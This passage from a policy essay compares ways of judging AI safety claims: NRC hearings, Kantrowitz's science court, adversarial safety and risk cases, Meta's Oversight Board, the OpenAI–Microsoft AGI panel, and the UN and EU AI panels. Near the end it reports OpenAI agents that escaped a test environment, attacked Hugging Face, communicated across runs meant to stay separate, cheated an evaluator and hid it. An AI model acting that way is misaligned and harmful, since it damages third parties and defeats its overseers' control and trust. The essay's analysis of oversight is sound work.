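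The NRC did not change the standing requirement. It also dropped a plan to let only lawyers represent organizations, which would have been hard on small citizens' groups. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC had defended that plan by saying that representatives without legal training often misunderstood the procedure and stated their claims unclearly. That is probably true, but it is also a good reason to provide these groups with lawyers.

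Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said that the hearing will never be the slowest step in licensing (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). But opponents must now argue much of their case before the staff publish a safety evaluation, which is often the best independent guide to an application's weak points. They can add contentions when new information appears, though after a set date a new issue must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record.

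In June 2026 the NRC also moved the hearing that the law requires for a new reactor, even when nobody objects, from near the end of the review to near the start. The NRC argues that public input is most useful then. TMIA, a campaign group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now takes place 30 days after the agency accepts an application and produces no findings. An early hearing is a better way to collect concerns, but it can't check a safety review that the staff have not yet written.

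### The science court

A licensing board rules on law, science and policy together, but Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, wanted a court for the science alone. In a 1967 article in the journal *Science*, he complained that governments took technical advice on large projects from scientists who were often also campaigning for or against those projects. He proposed an institution that would separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish its findings.

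In 1976 a task force that he chaired, part of an advisory group to President Ford, worked out a procedure:

1. An agency picks a dispute that matters to a coming policy decision.
2. Each side gets a case manager, a person or organization that believes in that side and will argue for it.
3. Both case managers accept a panel of judges. The judges are strong scientists from fields next to the disputed one, with no stake in the result.
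4. Each case manager submits a list of factual statements, and the other accepts or challenges every one. The statements that both accept become agreed facts.
5. The judges hear evidence and cross-examination on the remaining statements, under a referee who keeps order.
6. The judges publish their opinion of each disputed statement, including how uncertain it is. They do not recommend a policy.

Most of this procedure looks sensible. The fourth step may be the most valuable, because two hostile experts will often agree on more than the public would guess, and the hearing can then concentrate on their disagreements. Choosing judges from neighboring fields also deals with a problem with AI committees, whose members may share an employer's assumptions. A statistician or an expert in aircraft software could judge much of the evidence about a model without ever having worked for an AI developer.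 These judges would know less about the subject, but the case managers would explain it to them.

The most serious attempt to hold a science court came in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line from a power plant in North Dakota to the Minneapolis area, and farmers along the route worried about their health, animals and land. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered to hold a science court on the line's health and safety effects. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, followed the dispute and wrote about why the idea failed.

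The two sides never agreed on what the court would decide. Many farmers wanted to argue about whether the region needed the line at all, and why it had to cross farmland. A finding that the line was harmless would have left those questions open and given the utilities a strong talking point. The farmers also wanted construction to stop in the meantime, but it continued. In January 1978 Perpich sent state troopers to protect the construction crews, and the line went into service the next year.

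No government set up a permanent science court after that. The advisory group behind the plan lost its sponsor when Ford lost the 1976 election. Agencies had little reason to hand a difficult issue to a body they did not control, and many scientists disliked the idea of a panel issuing official truths. In the 1980s Kantrowitz ran small experiments at Dartmouth College where opponents on missile defense negotiated lists of statements that both could accept. The experiments suggest that this step can work when both sides are willing, which the Minnesota farmers were not.

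### Can a court rule on facts alone?

The main objection to the science court is that its judges could not separate facts from values. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and other critics argued that many technical disputes are really about who bears a risk and who decides, so a ruling on the facts would not settle them. Somebody also has to choose which facts the court examines, and that choice can favor one side. In Minnesota, for example, the governor chose health and safety as the subject of a proposed science court.

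There is a deeper version of the objection, which the philosopher Richard Rudner set out in 1953. No evidence is ever complete, so a scientist who accepts a claim must decide that the evidence is good enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a court has to say whether an AI model is safe. Let *p* be the probability that it is not, *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe model and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Releasing it is the better choice only if

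p < B / (B + L).

If a wrong release would be 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, release is justified only if the model is at least 99 percent likely to be safe. If it would be only nine times as bad, 90 percent is enough. Two judges who agree about the evidence can therefore give opposite rulings if they disagree about how bad each error would be.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977, Kantrowitz replied to his critics that separating facts from value judgments was difficult but worth attempting. He argued that when scientists present facts and recommendations together, the public and its elected representatives cannot tell which parts rest on evidence, and the scientists gain political power that nobody gave them. His procedure lets an opponent object to a value judgment presented as a fact.

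This reply is stronger if the court reports probabilities instead of verdicts. Judges could say that *p* is about 2 percent and let someone else decide whether that is low enough. For OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm," a technical panel could estimate how likely severe harm is, but it is not suited to deciding whether that likelihood is low enough. The method works less well for claims about a model's hidden aims, because experts disagree so much about what the evidence means that the probability might depend mainly on who the judges were.

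### Putting an AI system on trial

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose putting AI systems "on trial" in something close to a science court. The developer submits a safety case, and a competent outside team submits a risk case, which argues that the system could cause a catastrophe. The two sides respond to each other, ideally several times and partly in person, before the regulator decides.

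Clymer and colleagues propose having different people write a safety case and a risk case, because a reviewer who reads only a safety case may not notice what the developer left out. In September 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft that left many hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ, the firm that was supposed to check it, had approved the work without examining it properly. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that people had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He suggested replacing the safety case with a "risk case" to make engineers look for ways a system could fail. Keeping both documents and having different people write them seems better, since a company can write a complacent risk case too.

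An opposing team could challenge a risk case on many points. A developer that says its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe must show that its test tasks cover the dangerous strategies, that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model, and that the model will not gain the missing skills after release. It must also show that its testers are about as inventive as the people and AI systems that might cause harm. The opposing team needs only one good counter-example. It could get the model to solve a test task after the developer's testers had failed to do so, or describe an attack that the tests left out.

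The proposal is only a few paragraphs long, so it leaves most of the procedure open. Clymer and colleagues would also let the regulator fund the opposing team and then decide the case. It would be safer to copy the NRC and keep the judges separate from the staff who deal with the applicant every day.

### Who may object, and who pays

Deciding who has standing to challenge a decision is simple when it affects one person, as when a user appeals to Meta's Oversight Board over a deleted post. For a nuclear plant, standing can depend on how close a person lives to it. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen could harm anybody, so a rule based on distance would give standing to either everyone or no one.

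A challenger who fails to become a party can also lose access to the courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that none of the challengers to a private nuclear waste storage site could sue. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) reports that some of them had tried and failed to join the NRC's proceeding, while others had only sent in comments. The NRC has also proposed ending its boards' discretion to admit someone who lacks standing. It found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had used that discretion. The commissioners reversed the board in one, and in the other, Yucca Mountain, the party turned out to have standing.

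For AI, the law could name a permanent opponent, such as a public office with the right to contest any frontier safety case. Other people could join if they offered an admissible contention, whether or not they had a personal stake. The contention rule suits AI well because a safety case is a list of premises that an opponent can challenge one at a time. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case could easily have satisfied the rule with the CrowdStrike crash, which they used as a counterexample to the premise about stealth.

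For many nuclear opponents, money is a bigger obstacle than legal standing. Since the 1990s, Congress has barred the NRC from paying the expenses of people who intervene in its hearings. Nevada could fight the Yucca Mountain repository because it was a state and received some federal money to do so. A citizens' group usually has only volunteers and a few borrowed experts to face the company's lawyers and engineers.

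Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund risk-case teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Even at the price of an AAL-2 audit, a risk-case team would cost little compared with training a frontier model. A levy on developers could pay for it, provided the regulator chose the team.

It would be harder to keep the opponents honest. Few organizations have the skills, and many of them work for developers or hope to, so a team might hold back to protect its next contract. A rule against working for a developer for a year or two after opposing it would reduce the problem but also shrink an already small pool of qualified teams. A team paid to find faults might also exaggerate them, but this matters less because the developer will be there to answer.

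### The burden of proof

In a licensing hearing, the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* puts the burden on the applicant unless the judges order otherwise. The developer would also bear the burden in a hearing on an AI model before release, since the reviewer of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe. After a release, the burden usually shifts to the party challenging the developer. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state has to prove that OpenAI misled the public. The same doubtful evidence could therefore stop a release at a hearing but leave the company unpunished in a later lawsuit.

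Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe while a system is in use as one possible threshold, and sensibly say the limit should be lower for worse outcomes. Under the formula above, 0.1 percent is the right limit if a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as wrongly keeping a safe model off the market. Somebody should defend that ratio in public, and neither the developer nor the technical judges have any special claim to set it.

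Cases about hidden aims would depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof, because no developer can currently prove that a capable model has none and no critic can easily prove that it has some. The court would block every model capable enough for the question to matter if the developer bore the burden, and release them all if the critic did. A developer could avoid this problem by arguing a different claim, for example that its monitoring would catch the model even if the model had bad intentions. Both sides could test that claim with experiments.

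### Delay and secret evidence

Even the NRC's new schedule is too slow for AI. OpenAI was documenting always-on agents for Astra within four weeks of the model's release in September 2026. A standard hearing that started on the release date would finish in the second half of 2027, long after the product had changed. Delaying the release until the hearing ended would cost the developer a great deal and, unless the hearing also covered internal use, would tempt companies to use the model internally, where fewer outsiders could see it.

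Nuclear licensing offers a partial solution. The NRC can approve a reactor design once, and later applications using that design can have a faster hearing on what is new. An AI court could hold its long hearings on arguments that many safety cases share. The DeepMind premise about stealth is a good candidate, because it concerns how companies catch sabotage and hardly depends on the model. Each new model would then need only a short hearing, perhaps a few weeks, on its test results and any changes to its safeguards. The judges would have to reopen the shared argument if someone produced a counter-example.

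Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep monitoring a system after approval, and regulators to withdraw a certificate as soon as the evidence behind it fails. Continued monitoring and the option of withdrawal would let a court approve a model sooner, but only if it had the power and the will to stop a product with millions of users.

Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve by copying the NRC. The agency holds hearings on classified material at its headquarters, and the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* lets it set procedures for giving potential opponents access to sensitive information before they become parties. An AI court could do the same for jailbreak methods and security plans by having a small opposing team sign confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. The team could then write a full risk case for the judges and a shorter one for the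 public. But a citizens' group would be in an awkward position if its lawyers could read the evidence but not discuss it with the members, and everyone else would have to trust the judges.

An AI court should not copy the NRC's new limits on disclosure. Internal messages are usually a distraction in a dispute about the strength of a reactor's concrete, but they could be the most important evidence in a dispute about whether a developer noticed that its agents had escaped.

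## Panels created by a company: Meta's Oversight Board and the AGI verification panel

A company can create its own judge and promise to obey it, whereas a reactor company cannot avoid the NRC's judges because the law requires it to have a license. Meta has gone furthest in creating its own judge. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company on whether a post stays on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the company should not make so many decisions about speech and safety alone.

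Meta's Oversight Board judges posts and has no say over the safety of AI models, but it is worth studying because no AI developer has built a private court nearly as elaborate.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta pays the Oversight Board's members through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back the money it puts in. The trust owns a company that hires the staff and signs contracts with the members. Meta appointed the trustees (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*), who include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School.

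Meta also worked with the board's first co-chairs to choose the first members. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the board now picks its own members. A committee of members interviews candidates, the whole board votes on each one, and the managers of the trust's company make the formal appointment. Former Meta employees cannot serve, and neither can the spouses of current ones. Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. Unlike the American vaccine advisers, they can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and only if two-thirds of the other members vote for it and the managers and trustees agree.

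In July 2026 the Oversight Board had 20 members. The bylaws call for members from seven regions: the United States and Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Central and South Asia, and Asia Pacific and Oceania. If a region has no member, the board has six months to fix it. The regional spread gives the board some knowledge of local languages and politics, which helps when a post's meaning depends on the country. But members represent their regions only weakly, since nobody there votes for them and each region has about three members for hundreds of millions of users.

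Most cases come from users who have appealed to Meta and lost, but Meta can also refer cases to the board itself. A committee picks the cases that seem most important or most likely to set a precedent, and a majority of the full board can override its choices. A panel, usually of five members, then decides each case. The board has ruled on well over a hundred cases but received millions of appeals, so almost nobody who appeals gets a ruling. The board's value to ordinary users therefore depends on whether Meta applies its rulings to similar cases.

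The Oversight Board's power is weakest on policy. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a single post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations.

In the board's best-known case, Facebook, as Meta was then called, suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board agreed that Trump had broken the rules but held that a suspension with no end date was also against the rules. The company had to reconsider the penalty, but it chose the new one itself, a two-year suspension. During the review, the company refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how the platform's design had spread Trump's posts.

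By the end of 2024 the board had made 317 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 percent as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". News coverage tends to shorten this. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, for example, gives 75 percent as the share that Meta has implemented. The 74 percent includes unfinished work and things Meta says it was already doing, so it must overstate the board's real influence, though it is hard to say by how much.

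Meta has made some real changes. It began labeling content that people made or altered with AI, and it now gives users more specific notices when it removes a post after a government complaint. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

### The rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech about immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and began relying on user reports. These were probably the most important changes to its content policy since the board was founded, and Meta made them without first asking the board for an opinion, a step the rules allow but do not require.

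The board replied in April with decisions and 17 recommendations. It criticized Meta for a change "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*) and said that Meta had published nothing about any earlier study of the effects on human rights. According to The Daily Wire, the board let Meta leave up remarks about transgender people's use of bathrooms and ordered it to take down posts containing racist slurs. The board also asked for a report every six months on Community Notes, the system of user comments that replaced the fact-checkers.

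Meta had to delete a few posts, but the new policy stayed in place. Any panel that can rule on cases but not on the rules will have this problem when the company it judges writes the rules.

In the second half of 2025 Meta asked the board for advice on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States, and the board accepted its first review of how Meta disables accounts. In September 2026 FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that Meta would test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and that the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks. A month later the co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's conduct around elections, prompted partly by its handling of "No Kings", an Instagram account (Oversight Board 2026). Publicity is the board's main form of pressure on any question broader than a single post.

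### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft designed a very different panel to judge a single question, whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and for years their agreement included a clause that would cut back Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Because a great deal of money depended on the answer, OpenAI had a reason to claim it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute that claim.

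On October 28, 2025, the two companies announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any such declaration. OpenAI (2025) published the terms in a joint statement. Three things depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models through an API (the interface that other software uses), would last until AGI.
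- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel said.

The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence they would see or what test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding had not changed, but they did not publish the definition. The only public clue to it is a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this history. It is unclear whether the profit test was still in the contract by 2025.

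The kind of expert the panel needed would have depended on the test. Accountants could judge a profit forecast, but a company might reach $100 billion with a narrow product, or miss it with a very capable one sold cheaply. The charter's definition is closer to what most people mean by AGI but much harder to apply. Someone would have to decide which work counts, whether to weigh it by hours or wages, and how good the humans in the comparison should be. Labor economists would be as useful as AI researchers for most of these decisions.

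The panel lost most of its purpose before anyone had used it. The companies amended their agreement on April 27, 2026, and accounts differ on what remains of the AGI clause. Willison concluded that it was dead, "as far as I can tell". The statements by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft list the same terms and answer most of the question. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. The panel's verdict therefore no longer affects payments or exclusivity.

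Neither company mentioned the panel or the research methods. Under the published terms, the panel could still exist, with only the research methods left to decide. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (reported by The New Stack, a technology news site, and quoted by Siegler). OpenAI probably considers the whole arrangement finished, although the companies have not formally announced its end.

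Brockman made that remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when the panel would have been most useful. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test. A panel could have asked for Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, found no GDPval score in the launch materials.

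The AGI panel had one advantage over Meta's board because two companies with opposing interests created it, so each had a reason to stop the other from choosing friendly members. Commercial arbitration works the same way. However, the two companies could also agree to drop the panel, and the public had no part in the contract. Only OpenAI could start the process, so if it had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had no claim to verify.

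### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, before it had met. The council's eight outside members were to meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of Google's AI work and publish a summary. Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Thousands signed a petition against her. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly.

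The council's failure is usually blamed on a bad choice of members. Schuett and colleagues draw that lesson and suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members. The speed of the closure also matters. Google could end the council with an announcement because the council had no contract, money or legal existence of its own.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an 11-member ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. One of them was Miles Brundage, who later proposed the AI Assurance Levels. Like the FDA's advisers on aducanumab, the board members had no stronger form of protest than resigning.

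### Five questions about a company's judge

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions. Companies answered these questions very differently when they set up the three panels to judge or advise them on technology.

| Question | Meta's Oversight Board | AGI verification panel | Google's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it responsible for? | Rulings on content; advice on policy | Checking a declaration of AGI by OpenAI | Advice on the ethics of Google's AI work |
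| What is its legal form? | A company owned by a trust | A term in a contract between two companies | None of its own |
| Who sits on it? | 20 experts from around the world, whom the board now selects | No names published | Eight outsiders whom Google chose |
| How does it decide, and does that bind? | Majority vote; binding on posts only | Rule not published; the verdict would have changed what the companies owed each other | Discussion only |
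| What resources does it have? | Money in a trust; information from Meta | Not published | Four planned meetings a year |

A company can weaken a panel it created by cutting its funding. Meta had put more than $200 million into the Oversight Board by 2025, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. In May the company agreed to add $13 million, which CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* says will keep the board running through 2028. The full $13 million is less than half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024.

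There is no evidence that Meta cut the money to punish the board for its criticism. Platformer's sources mention budget pressure and a shift toward automated moderation. But a board that depends on one company for its next grant has to consider the risk of losing it whenever it writes a harsh decision, whatever the company intends. The irrevocable trust protects only the money that Meta has already paid.

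A panel can run short of cases and information as well as money. Platformer also reported that Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can omit or delay information it supplies, or bury the important part in a long document. They advise boards to cross-check several sources and to build good relations with a few trusted employees.

A company can bypass a panel when the panel's responsibilities leave out the important decisions, or when the company chooses which decisions to send to it. Meta did this with its rules in 2025 and Axon did it with the drones. OpenAI could avoid a panel on AGI even more easily, because its president could announce an "era" without making the formal declaration that would once have called for one.

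How easily a company can abolish a panel depends mostly on the panel's legal form. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, calls the board a body that "exists at the whim of its creator", with rulings that "technically bind no one". Schuett and colleagues do count the rulings as binding, because an outside board can hold a company to a contract. In practice, the two views differ little. The contract is real, but breaking it can lead at worst to a claim for breach of contract, which a user whose post Meta deleted is unlikely to be able to bring.

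The form still makes a practical difference. Google got rid of its council in about a week, while Meta has had to plan years ahead and negotiate. The trust could even outlast its relationship with Meta, since one option discussed in April was a new body that would do similar work for other companies. More clients would make the board less dependent on any one of them, and several companies, including AI developers, have an obvious need for it. But Meta apparently has some control over whether the board can take other clients, and according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which summarizes a report by Engadget, it has so far declined to let this go forward.

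### What company panels do well

Despite all this, company panels have three advantages that courts and agencies find hard to match.

A company can create a panel quickly, and the panel can sometimes rule quickly. Meta set up the Oversight Board without needing a new law. In December 2023 the board decided two cases about posts from the Israel–Hamas war in 12 days, much faster than the quickest of the NRC's new hearing tracks. An AI panel would be slower, because a safety case is far more complex than a post, but it could still be quick enough to rule before a release.

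Panels created by a company can also get access by agreement. A developer that would fight a government demand for its jailbreak methods might show them to a panel whose members had signed a contract and had no power to fine it. Schuett and colleagues note that a board of employees gets information more easily than an outside board but is easier to disband and intimidate. An embedded evaluator is one attempt to combine an employee board's access with an outside board's protection.

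Consent is probably the most valuable of the three. A company can agree to let someone judge matters that the law does not reach. The First Amendment bars the US government from ordering Meta to delete most lawful posts, but Meta can let a private board do so. Similarly, a developer could immediately give a panel a veto over using a new model internally, without waiting for a legislature to decide whether to regulate internal use. A company that has chosen its judge also has less reason to spend years appealing.

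A developer can withdraw its consent to a panel, and is most likely to do so when a ruling would be expensive. To make the panel more credible, it could make withdrawal harder by paying several years of the panel's costs in advance, publishing the contract and the test, and sending the panel every model that reaches a set risk tier instead of choosing cases. It could also promise a long notice period, perhaps two years, before ending the arrangement or narrowing its scope.

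California's SB 53 could give such a promise legal force, because it already requires the largest developers to follow their own safety plans. If a developer wrote into its plan that it would not release a model over the panel's objection, ignoring the panel could break state law as well as a private contract. The developer could still amend the plan, but it would have to publish the change and explain it. The law's fines are small next to the revenue from a new model, so the embarrassment might matter more.

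## Scientific panels with seats by country: the UN and EU panels on AI

Meta's Oversight Board must have members from seven regions. Governments applied a similar rule to two scientific panels that began work in 2026, one at the United Nations and one in the European Union. The idea comes from legislatures, which spread their seats so that each part of a country has a representative. But the panels' members are experts who serve as individuals, and voters did not choose them and cannot remove them.

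### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for members, which drew more than 2,600 applications, according to a United Nations transcript. He sent the Assembly 40 names for the 40 seats, so governments could vote on his choices but had no other candidates to consider. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 for three years.

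In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes itself as gender balanced, with members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Its members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. India therefore has as many seats as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. This is normal for the UN, but it means the panel represents countries much better than it represents people.

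Members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but some work for companies with a large stake in AI. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* mentions a research head at Google DeepMind and a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory.

The panel's job is to summarize existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and to write shorter briefs when it sees a need. The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments. The panel's mandate does not cover military AI or certification. The panel depends on evidence that others choose to publish.

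The Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel from existing resources when the UN was short of money. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth, have since contributed money or help in kind.

### The preliminary report and its critics

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarized it for reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

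A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized how the panel had reached its findings (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They pointed out that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's report gives a "broad consensus", with a note that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not show who disagreed or about what.

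This criticism is mostly right. The panel did list questions it could not answer confidently, such as how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. That list shows where evidence is thin, but readers still can't tell whether 39 members supported a finding or only 25. Ressa told reporters that the panel included findings only when they had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule is cautious for a scientific summary but less so for safety, because the report could omit a warning that a third of the members believe.

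The critics also said that the panel had not shown its independence. It named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Its secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate on technology. Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of capture. They asked the panel to publish its methods, meeting summaries and minority positions. They also asked the UN and its member states for pooled funding and a conflict-of-interest committee that could exclude members from particular topics. Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

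Another complaint was that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied on benchmark scores and forecasts that came largely from developers or groups close to them. This seems hard to avoid, since the panel can't test frontier models itself, but it could at least mark which findings depend on developers' own claims.

The panel does not seem to have replied directly to its critics, but it has answered one of their questions, whether governments could filter its reports. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The release does not cover members' interests. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of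 Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers could have judged them for themselves if the panel had published its members' declarations in July.

### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

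The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closest to judging a safety claim in September 2026, when it published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The panel used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and other research. The brief reports that the agents communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable ones. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but made no recommendations.

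Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected to the panel's framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. In their view, the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery, even though corporate liability law already gave governments enough reason to act.

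The objection is only partly fair. In its press release, the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and its brief discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove what caused a harm. OpenAI could also have both been careless and trained agents that pursued the wrong goals. But the critics are right that a panel's choice of case and wording affects policy even when it recommends nothing. Governments that see the attack as a training problem will probably fund research, while those that see it as negligence will go to court, as California did in November.

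### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's panel has more power than the UN's because it advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The rules call for at least one expert from each country in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and no more than three from any country. At least 80 percent of the experts must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world.

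Experts on the EU panel must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers. Each one must publish a declaration of interests, which is the individual disclosure that the Umeå researchers want from the UN. The AI Office has to manage any conflicts that arise.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", which works in four steps:

1. Members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 operations.
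2. A simple majority of the panel approves the alert.
3. The panel sends it to the AI Office with the relevant facts, its reasons and the provider's contact details.
4. The AI Office can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. The Commission can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

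The EU panel can raise a concern that the Commission would prefer to leave alone. This avoids one weakness of the FDA's committees, which give advice only when the FDA asks for it. However, the panel can't block a release or fine anyone, and the Commission appoints its members and decides how to respond to its alerts.

Getting evidence is harder. If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer, but the office may refuse. The panel might then have to base an alert on public documents and its members' own tests. That could still be enough, because the standard for an alert, "reason to suspect", is fairly low.

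The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on June 1. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the experts, who include Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, and Miles Brundage, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels. Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, is the Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

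No public report of a qualified alert had appeared by early December 2026, although the panel could have sent one without announcing it. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, some about model safety, security and outside evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* does not mention an alert that prompted them, so the office seems to have acted on its own.

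### National quotas or the best evaluators

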